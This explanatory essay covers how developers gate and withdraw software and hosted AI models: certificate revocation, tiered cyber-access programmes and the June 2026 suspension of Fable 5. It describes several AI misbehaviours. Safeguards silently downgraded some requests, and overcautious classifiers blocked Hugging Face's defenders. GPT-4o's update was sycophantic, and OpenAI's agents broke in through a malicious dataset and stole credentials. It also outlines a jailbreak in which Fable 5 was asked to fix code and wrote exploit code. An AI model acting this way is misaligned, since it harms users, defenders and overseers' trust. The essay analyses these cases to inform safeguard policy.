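A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide how much of the model's ability to provide for each customer and each request, without having to lock anyone else's chips. Apple has long made similar distinctions between software developers.

### Apple's special permissions

Apple grants some iPhone entitlements only to developers who apply and explain why they need them. Notifications normally make no sound when a phone is muted, but the maker of a glucose monitor can ask Apple for permission to send "critical alerts", which play a sound anyway. Apple puts the permission in a signed file that the phone checks, so other developers cannot add it to their own apps without Apple's approval.

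Apple also allows limited releases. Developers can send an unfinished app to up to 10,000 outside testers through its TestFlight service, and each test version expires after 90 days. Organisations with at least 100 employees can apply to an enterprise programme, which lets them give apps to their own staff without App Review.

Facebook abused Apple's enterprise programme. In January 2019 TechCrunch reported that it had used its enterprise certificate to give members of the public, some of them teenagers, an app that monitored their phone activity. Apple then cancelled the certificate. Apple had checked Facebook's identity, but that check did not show who was installing the apps.

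### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

The two differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. According to Anthropic's launch post, the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one area and keep the others. It gave its cybersecurity partners the model without the cyber safeguards, and planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones.

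Anthropic has since used a two-stage check on another model, Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe examines the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage. The probe takes little compute, and the more careful second check runs only on the few requests that need it.

Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate was probably close to zero for people writing marketing copy and must have been far higher for security analysts. The average also does not show how many of the flagged requests were dangerous. If one session in 10,000 comes from a malicious user, and the classifiers catch every one of them while intervening in 5% of all sessions, 499 of every 500 flagged sessions still belong to harmless users. The one in 10,000 is a guess, but any realistic figure leads to the same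 problem. A classifier that reads only the request will mostly stop harmless users, so the developer needs to know something about who is asking.

The classifiers greatly limited what the public could do. In the models' system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers sent so many of those tasks to Opus 4.8. But the stronger abilities were still in the weights, so anyone who got past the classifiers had roughly what a Mythos customer had. Reports of such a bypass led to the brief suspension of both models that month.

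According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that one safeguard would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. A researcher using Fable 5 to build another AI could have received weaker answers without knowing why. After researchers and other users complained, Anthropic agreed to be more open about the safeguard.

Anthropic called its launch settings deliberately cautious and has since loosened them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Fable 5.1 brought 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. In most applications, Fable 5.2 now passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says developers using the API must set up this fallback themselves.

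### From an invited group to an application form

Anthropic first restricted a model in this way in April 2026, when it started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners and other organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

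In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

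By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the head start was useful, but it was temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, but only about 200 had them. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues that a capability limited to 200 organisations hardly helps the industry as a whole.

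Being on the list was also a commercial advantage, because a security company with access could build products that its competitors could not match. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

In October Anthropic opened a more systematic route by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously reduced the safeguards only on less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2:

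| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team | authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

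The Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews new applications with the US government. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still have some requests refused.

Anthropic also shares some of the model's abilities without letting people prompt it. Enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst misuse comes from people who can steer the model directly. That argument is sound for patches, but a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the safety of this arrangement depends heavily on ensuring that customers scan only code they own.

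### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity customers, Daybreak, has two tiers. In late 2026, its help page described Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most security teams. Blue reduces refusals in several models, but not in the strongest general models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those refuse less only in Daybreak Red, which is for organisations that do authorised attack testing. Anthropic offers more access at the entry level, since even its lowest tier includes Mythos.

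Red customers can also use models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. One is GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol optimised for tasks such as finding unknown flaws. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI also trained it to block especially risky requests, such as looking for weak points in live systems. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red.

After a company is approved for Daybreak, an administrator must still enable it for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding tool the user must then switch it on for a request. The company can therefore keep the extra abilities away from employees who don't need them and from its public-facing products.

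In an earlier blog post quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet OpenAI does decide centrally who gets the best tools, even if it intends to approve most applicants. It reviews every application to Daybreak, and one of its criteria is how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general.

### What checking a customer can establish

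Both companies can learn a lot about an applicant. Individuals applying to Anthropic show a physical passport or other government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, it also needs evidence that it does red teaming, such as testers with recognised certificates or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile. A working payment method provides a little more evidence, though criminals can use stolen cards.

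The companies also try to ensure that only the approved customer uses the account. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts requests only from approved network addresses. These measures work well against thieves, but they cannot stop a customer from lending someone the key or typing in another person's questions.

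Intent is much harder to check. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but a competent criminal will not state it. A legitimate tester and a criminal may ask for the same attack on the same program, and the only difference is whether the target's owner has agreed. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it has no simple way to verify this when a request arrives.

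A provider may need to know its users' citizenship because US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. The provider can check a passport when a user applies for access, but later it has only a login and a network address, which do not show the citizenship of the person using the account. The address does not even reliably show which country the person is in, because anyone can route traffic through a server elsewhere.

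An organisation's real loyalties can be just as unclear. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Anthropic had given a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. It also cites a source close to the company, who said that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic withdrew its access without any threat from the government. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* repeats an unconfirmed claim by one unnamed person that officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos 5. A telecom company's name and registration are easy to verify, so if the White House was right, the failure was in checking who had influence over the customer.

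Resellers can also give access to people the developer has never met. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or build it into products for others, and refers those who want to serve outside clients to a partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a customer offers. It accepts services in which the customer's own staff run the model and clients see only the finished work, but it does not yet approve products that let clients write their own prompts. These rules help when customers follow them, but a customer who breaks them still has a genuine identity and a valid account, as with Facebook's certificate.

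Anthropic therefore also monitors what customers do after approval. It retains their data partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually.

### Copying a model through ordinary accounts

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It requires accounts that can ask a large number of questions and does not require a break-in. The new model is usually weaker than the original, but whoever trained it has its weights and can publish them without safeguards.

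In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account low enough to stop copying on this scale would annoy many paying customers.

The price would not prevent this copying either. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $800,000, plus a smaller amount for the questions. That is less than 1% of the cost of building a leading model from scratch, though the copier also needs a decent model to start from and computing power to train it.

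Anthropic's distillation classifier sends suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so that anyone trying to copy the stronger model learns from a weaker one. But Anthropic tells users when this happens, which presumably lets a careful copier discard those answers. Hiding the switch would spoil more of the copier's data, but it would also mislead honest users whom the classifier flags by mistake. The anger over Fable 5's silent downgrades suggests that honest users would not easily accept this.

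Identity checks could make it more expensive to create thousands of false accounts. However, the strict checks apply to people who want access with fewer safeguards, which someone trying to copy a model's general coding or reasoning ability does not need.

### When the safeguards blocked a defender

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done before it knew who the intruder was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

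Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with AI agents running on frontier models hosted by other companies. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

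The attacking models had faced no such obstacle. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced their refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure their full ability.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that won't refuse to examine the evidence. His business depends on open models, but the complaint is hard to dismiss. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, went further, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports both reactions.

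Sacks concludes more than the incident supports. GLM-5.2 read the records of an attack, which is much less dangerous than inventing a new one. The case is therefore a good argument for letting defenders analyse malicious material, but only a weak argument for removing limits on writing it. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, which is easier for a company with plenty of AI hardware than for a hospital or a small business.

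OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and urging other defenders to apply. Anthropic's Defense tier, introduced in October, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. Both offers mainly help defenders who sign up in advance. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. A defender who applied to Anthropic on the first day would have spent about half of that time waiting for an answer, even if the company met its two-day target.

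## How software is revoked after release

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a customer by refusing the next request, but Apple and Microsoft often have to act on programs already on other people's computers. They can do this in several ways, which affect users very differently.

### Five ways to withdraw a program

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but does not delete installed copies. When Apple removed the game Fortnite from the iPhone store in August 2020 over a payments dispute, people who had installed it could keep playing but could no longer get updates. If the app has a security flaw, removal can leave existing users worse off, because the developer can no longer send them a fix through the store.

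Closing a developer's account removes all of their apps from the store and prevents new submissions, but installed copies generally keep running. This does more to stop future apps than those already released, and a developer with a second account under another name can keep publishing.

Revoking a certificate affects copies already installed, because a device can then refuse to run everything signed with the corresponding key, including harmless programs. When Apple revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate in 2019, it also disabled the in-house apps that Facebook's employees used at work. Windows is less strict. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) reports that it treats a program with a revoked certificate as unsigned and warns of an "unknown publisher". Apps from the iPhone App Store are mostly unaffected when a developer's certificate is revoked, because Apple signs them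 again with its own key before delivering them.

Blocking a file by its hash affects only that file, so the publisher's other programs keep working. On a Mac, Apple can do this by revoking the notarisation ticket. A developer's post on Apple's forum, *Programmatically Detected if a Notarization Ticket has been Revoked*, describes an app whose signature was still valid, although Apple's tool reported that Gatekeeper would block it. The user still has the file but can't open it in the normal way.

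The most drastic option is to delete installed copies. Apple did this in July 2019 to part of the video-calling program Zoom, which was not malware. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *A Short History of Malware Protection in macOS*, an old version of Zoom had installed a small web server in a hidden folder. The server stayed active after the user uninstalled Zoom, could reinstall the program on its own and had a security flaw. The company could not fix this alone, since many affected users had probably forgotten they ever had the program. Apple added the server to the targets of its Malware Removal Tool and silently sent the updated tool to Macs on 10 July.

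### How a device finds out

An authority that revokes a certificate can also stop publishing it, but APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) notes that this is not enough because other people have stored copies. Their devices need a way to detect that the certificate has been revoked.

In the older method, the authority publishes a list of the serial numbers of all the certificates it has revoked, and each device periodically downloads the whole list. The device can then check a program without a connection, but it can't detect revocations made since its last download. Macs used to keep a local database that Apple updated every couple of weeks, so a revocation could take two weeks or more to reach every active Mac, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020).

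The standard method for checking a certificate online is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The device sends the serial number of a single certificate to the authority's server, which replies that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. This lets a Mac block software within minutes of a revocation, but it also reveals to the server something about what people are running. Apple's checks were originally unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could learn this too. The request identified the developer's certificate rather than the app, but that is often enough to guess the app.

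A device can store the server's answer about a certificate for a while to avoid checking again at every launch. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022) reports that Apple lengthened this period from 5 minutes to 12 hours after trouble with its server in 2020. This made Macs less dependent on the server, but a Mac that had received a "good" answer could keep trusting the certificate for up to 12 hours after it was revoked.

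Notarisation has its own online check, which covers the individual program rather than its publisher's certificate. In 2020, Macs normally ran this check only once for each piece of code.

XProtect, the Mac's built-in antivirus software, looks for patterns shared by files in a malware family, so it can recognise an altered copy that a hash would miss. Apple updates XProtect's rules most weeks without notifying users, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Silently updated security data files in Tahoe* (2025). If XProtect finds malware when a user opens a program, it alerts them and suggests moving the program to the Trash. A companion program, XProtect Remediator, scans the Mac in the background about once a day, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How does XProtect?* (2024).

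The new rules reach Macs by two routes, iCloud and Software Update. The Eclectic Light Company's *How XProtect is updated* (2026) found that the commands for requesting updates behave inconsistently across the three latest versions of macOS. Even a careful owner may therefore have trouble making sure a Mac has the latest rules.

### When the check gets no answer

The device can't complete the check if it is offline or the server is down. It must then either run the program anyway (which engineers call failing open, or soft-fail) or refuse to run it (failing closed).

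A revocation server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If devices fail closed, nobody can open programs that need the check during those hours, even harmless ones. If they fail open, revoked programs can run during those hours and whenever an attacker blocks the connection. An attacker can choose when to block it, so failing open protects people better against accidents than against someone who prepares for the check.

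Under the industry's rules, a device should treat a program as unsigned if it can't check for revocation, but Kim and colleagues found that Windows ran such programs as trusted unless it had evidence of a revocation. This makes sense when a laptop is temporarily offline, but Windows can't distinguish a temporary interruption from a permanent one. The researchers found 788 certificates that gave no address for checking revocation, and 13 revocation lists that were never available during the study. One list's web domain had lapsed and was for sale, so a buyer could have decided which of the certificates that relied on the list counted as revoked.

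Even organisations with strict security rules often choose to fail open. The US military's guide for macOS, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Apple macOS 26 (Tahoe) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), requires Macs to check whether a user's smart-card certificate has been revoked, but lets the user log in if the server is unreachable. Apple fails closed when it has more reason for suspicion, such as when a business's in-house iPhone app is first launched.

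### How long revocation takes

*The Broken Shield* is still the most thorough study of revocation on Windows, though its data are from 2017. Kim and colleagues gathered 145,582 code-signing certificates and found 215 revocation lists that covered them. A list gives the date a revocation takes effect, which may be earlier than the day the certificate authority announced it. To find the announcement dates, the researchers downloaded every list daily from April to September 2017 and recorded 2,617 new entries.

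The researchers then found malware signed with 254 of those certificates and, for each one, counted the days from the malware's first detection to the certificate's appearance on a revocation list. The average delay was 171.4 days, although industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after an alert unless the owner had a good reason for delay. The median was 38 days and the longest delay was 1,553, so a minority of very slow cases pulled up the average. The study could measure delays only for certificates that authorities eventually revoked, so it left out the worst cases, in which they never did.

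Certificate authorities also cannot revoke abused certificates that nobody has reported. To estimate how many were in use, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one source lists 300 abused certificates, another lists 200, and 60 are on both lists. The first list contains 30% of the second, so it probably contains about 30% of all abused certificates, which puts the total at about 1,000. With data from Symantec and VirusTotal, this method gave weekly averages between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates that criminals had used to sign malware, 2.74 times as many as appeared in the two sources. The real number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

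A revocation can also fail to invalidate malware if the authority chooses the wrong date. Many signatures carry a timestamp from an independent service, which keeps a program valid after its certificate expires. When an authority revokes the certificate, it can invalidate every signature made with it, including those on legitimate programs, or it can pick a later date and leave earlier signatures valid. Authorities picked a later date in 83% of the revocations that Kim and colleagues examined. Any malware a thief had signed before that date stayed valid. The paper's detailed analysis reports 45 certificates with this mistake and 250 malicious files that stayed valid as a result, while its summary gives 62 and 402. In the worst case, the date was 1,019 days too late.

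*MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) examined 857 revoked certificates linked to Mac malware. The average time from issue to revocation was 161 days, the median was one day, and for a tenth of the certificates it was 576 days or more. These figures are not comparable with the Windows delays, which are measured from when someone detects the malware. The one-day median may also be a poor measure of Apple's speed, because if Apple sometimes backdates a revocation to the day of issue, as Windows certificate authorities do, a slow revocation would look immediate.

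Revocation times varied widely. In August 2025 Apple revoked a certificate less than 12 hours after a password stealer signed with it first appeared on VirusTotal, though it had notarised the program six weeks earlier. Another certificate remained valid for 9.7 years after a malicious file signed with it reached VirusTotal. Attigah and Igbe suggest that Apple should work more closely with antivirus companies, which would probably help in cases like that. But it would not have helped with a certificate linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group, which lasted 721 days, because Apple revoked it a week before any antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged the file.

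### Microsoft's list of dangerous drivers

Drivers are programs that let the operating system use hardware such as a printer or graphics card. Many run in the kernel, where a flaw can give an attacker control of the whole computer. Attackers therefore sometimes install an old, legitimately signed driver with a known flaw and exploit it.

Revoking a driver's certificate does not stop Windows from loading the driver, because the Windows kernel never checks revocation lists. Huntress, a security company, explains that drivers load before the computer has a network connection and that the checks would slow startup. Microsoft instead keeps a blocklist of dangerous drivers on the computer itself.

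For years, many Windows computers had an outdated copy of Microsoft's vulnerable driver blocklist. The Stack reported in 2022 that a fully updated Windows 10 machine still had a list from December 2019. Microsoft's *The vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release* says the company had been updating the list only with full releases of Windows, a problem it addressed that October. Microsoft now says that it typically updates the list once or twice a year with major Windows releases, and offers the latest version as an optional update. If a newly listed driver is already running, the block takes effect only after the computer restarts.

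Microsoft also leaves some known dangerous drivers off the version of its blocklist that most people get, because blocking a driver can disable a device or crash the computer. *Microsoft Windows inconsistent driver blocking* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, concludes that the blocklist does not adequately block known-vulnerable drivers. CISA found that some entries may not work as intended, and that others had been missing from people's computers for longer than the monthly update cycle would explain. Microsoft replied that the shorter list is deliberate and that organisations can install the full one if they accept the risk of these failures.

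In April 2026 Microsoft began to end Windows' default trust in a large group of old drivers. These drivers had certificates from outside authorities under a programme that Microsoft ended in 2021, but Windows had continued to trust many of them. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) explains that, under the new policy, Windows accepts a driver only if Microsoft has certified it or put it on a list of reputable older ones. An attacker can no longer get an old driver accepted just because nobody has blocked it yet. Microsoft still needs the blocklist for flawed drivers that it certified itself.

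Before enforcing the new policy, Windows monitors which drivers the computer uses for 250 hours and at least three restarts, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. Waxman had announced 100 hours. If the computer loads a driver that the policy would block, Windows allows it and starts counting again. This avoids disabling older hardware, such as a scanner, without warning, but a computer that regularly uses an untrusted driver may never get the protection.

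### Blocking and deleting too much

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, ordinary apps on Macs around the world opened very slowly or not at all. The cause was Apple's OCSP server, which Macs contacted to check whether a developer's certificate had been revoked. The check was designed to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection launched apps normally. But the server was still reachable and not working properly, so connected Macs kept waiting for an answer.

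Apple fixed the problem within hours. It attributed the problem to a configuration error on its server, made worse by another in the network that delivers its data, according to 9to5Mac's *Recent server outage reveals potential Mac privacy concerns*. The separate notarisation check was unaffected. Apple promised an encrypted check, better protection against server failure and a setting to let users opt out. 9to5Mac later reported that Apple had introduced the encrypted check but not the opt-out. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023), on Michael Tsai's blog, recorded that Apple had removed its promise of an opt-out from its support page by late September 2023.

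Unlike the outage, which accidentally blocked programs nobody wanted to revoke, Amazon's deletion of e-books in July 2009 was intentional. A publisher had sold Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without holding the US rights. Amazon removed them from its store, then deleted the copies customers had already bought and refunded the price. One student sued after the deletion left their school notes on *1984* without the text they referred to.

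Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called its solution "stupid". Amazon later offered to restore the books. In a settlement that autumn, it agreed not to delete purchased works from Kindles in the United States unless the customer consents or does not pay, a court or regulator orders the deletion, or the deletion is needed to remove harmful code.

Apple deleted Zoom's web server to protect Mac owners, whereas Amazon had used much the same technical power to delete its customers' copies for the benefit of a copyright holder. Amazon could have stopped the sales and compensated the copyright holder without deleting anything from customers' Kindles. Deletion is easier to justify when the installed copy endangers the person who has it, though even then blocking the copy would often be enough. Blocking is also safer if the company has made a mistake, because it can lift a block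 but may not be able to restore what it deleted.

### What effective revocation needs

Revocation needs an identifier that matches the harmful program and as little else as possible. Notarisation helps because Apple keeps a copy of every program it notarises. If one turns out to be malicious, Apple can use the file and its hashes to write rules for XProtect.

The device also has to keep checking whether a certificate has been revoked. Macs originally checked certificates online only when someone first opened a downloaded app, so they could miss a later revocation. Apple extended the checks in 2019, and by that October Macs ran them whenever they loaded executable code.

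The hardest requirement to meet is that users must be unable or unwilling to override a revocation check. Attigah and Igbe found that 93% of the 44,804 malicious Mac files they studied were unsigned, so there was no certificate to revoke. Unsigned programs can still run if criminals persuade users to approve them, for instance by disguising them as free copies of paid software. After its first launch, one common password stealer copies itself and removes the marker that would make Gatekeeper inspect the copy.

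Apple has responded by making its warnings harder to bypass. Six Colors (2026) reports that most scammers then switched to persuading people to paste commands into Terminal, the Mac's text-based control program, and that Apple has since added a warning there too. These warnings can help people who are being tricked, because they don't want malware and may stop once they understand what they are doing. Someone who knowingly wants a blocked program will keep going, and a Mac's owner can override the block.

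## Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's servers

A Mac's owner can override Apple's block on a program because the program is already on the Mac. Users of a hosted model have no copy of it, so the operator decides which weights to run for each request, or whether to run any at all.

The operator can choose how much to withdraw. The mildest step is to rewrite the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. The operator can also add a filter that blocks one kind of request, or serve an older set of weights under the same model name. If that is not enough, it can refuse requests from one account or from everyone. All these changes happen on the server, so users don't have to install anything and can't decline them.

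### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and found the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company undid the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, quickly reducing much of the harm. On Monday it began switching users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Free users were switched back before paying users, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI then had about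 500 million active users. By contrast, an app developer who ships a bad update normally has to publish another one and wait for people's phones to install it.

Noticing the fault was the slow part. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Once it noticed the fault, OpenAI could return to a satisfactory older version, which a company can't do if every version has the fault.

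### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

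At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The department used its export-control powers, but that does not settle whether access to a hosted model is legally an export.

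CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

The government's stated concern was that hostile actors could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its national security defences, which could take a few weeks. Transformer infers that officials wanted to stop the release for everyone, and that they knew an order about foreigners would do it. The official's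 remarks support the first inference more clearly than the second.

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if governments withdrew models over such narrow bypasses, they would essentially halt all new frontier releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

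These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the government was worried about what a bypass might eventually give an attacker, while Anthropic described what this one had produced so far. Nearly all the public detail about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code that it described on 30 June. The government's motives are also open to question, because the Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Transformer, this history makes it hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company they disliked.

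Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for almost three weeks.

### What weaker models could do

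During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether the bypass had given Amazon's researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. It reports that many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It then tried eight models on the one exploit, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

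This is good evidence that the answers in the report added little to the danger. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers might have got more serious help by trying it on harder targets. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself. It does cite some outside support for Fable 5's safeguards in general, saying that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

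Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one would have to look very safe to get through. A bypass may therefore unblock only requests within this safety margin, which is how Anthropic explains the Amazon finding. When it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, which would unblock far more.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic would have records of the failed attempts and could suspend the account. Malware authors, by contrast, can often test their files against antivirus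 software without alerting the defender.

The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so it is hard to judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. The safety benefit was probably small, because weaker models could already do what the classifier now blocked. But a narrow filter was far less disruptive than keeping the whole model offline.

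### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | widely available tools can already do the same | the jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
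| Breadth | it works for a narrow task | it works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | one or two prompts are enough |
| Discoverability | finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | the technique is already well known online |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain. It would probably score low on breadth too, although the public evidence covers only a few tasks. It might score high on ease, because the method sounds like an ordinary request to fix code. Its discoverability presumably rose once Anthropic described it publicly.

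A government that used the scores to trigger withdrawal would need a rule for combining them. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5. A harmless but easy trick might score 1, 1, 5 and 4, while a powerful jailbreak that only a few experts could find and use might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. Adding gives 11 and 12, and multiplying gives 20 and 25, so neither method separates the two cases by much. It would make more sense to consider withdrawal only when the capability gain is high, and to use ease and discoverability to decide how quickly to act. The scores would also need regular updates, since a secret technique can leak and other models can become as capable.

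Anthropic has not proposed withdrawing a model automatically at any score. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. The companies drafting the framework also sell AI models or access to them, so a government would want someone independent to check their scores. Amazon's part in the June case shows that such companies sometimes report each other's flaws, even when they are business partners.

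### A legal duty to be able to stop a model

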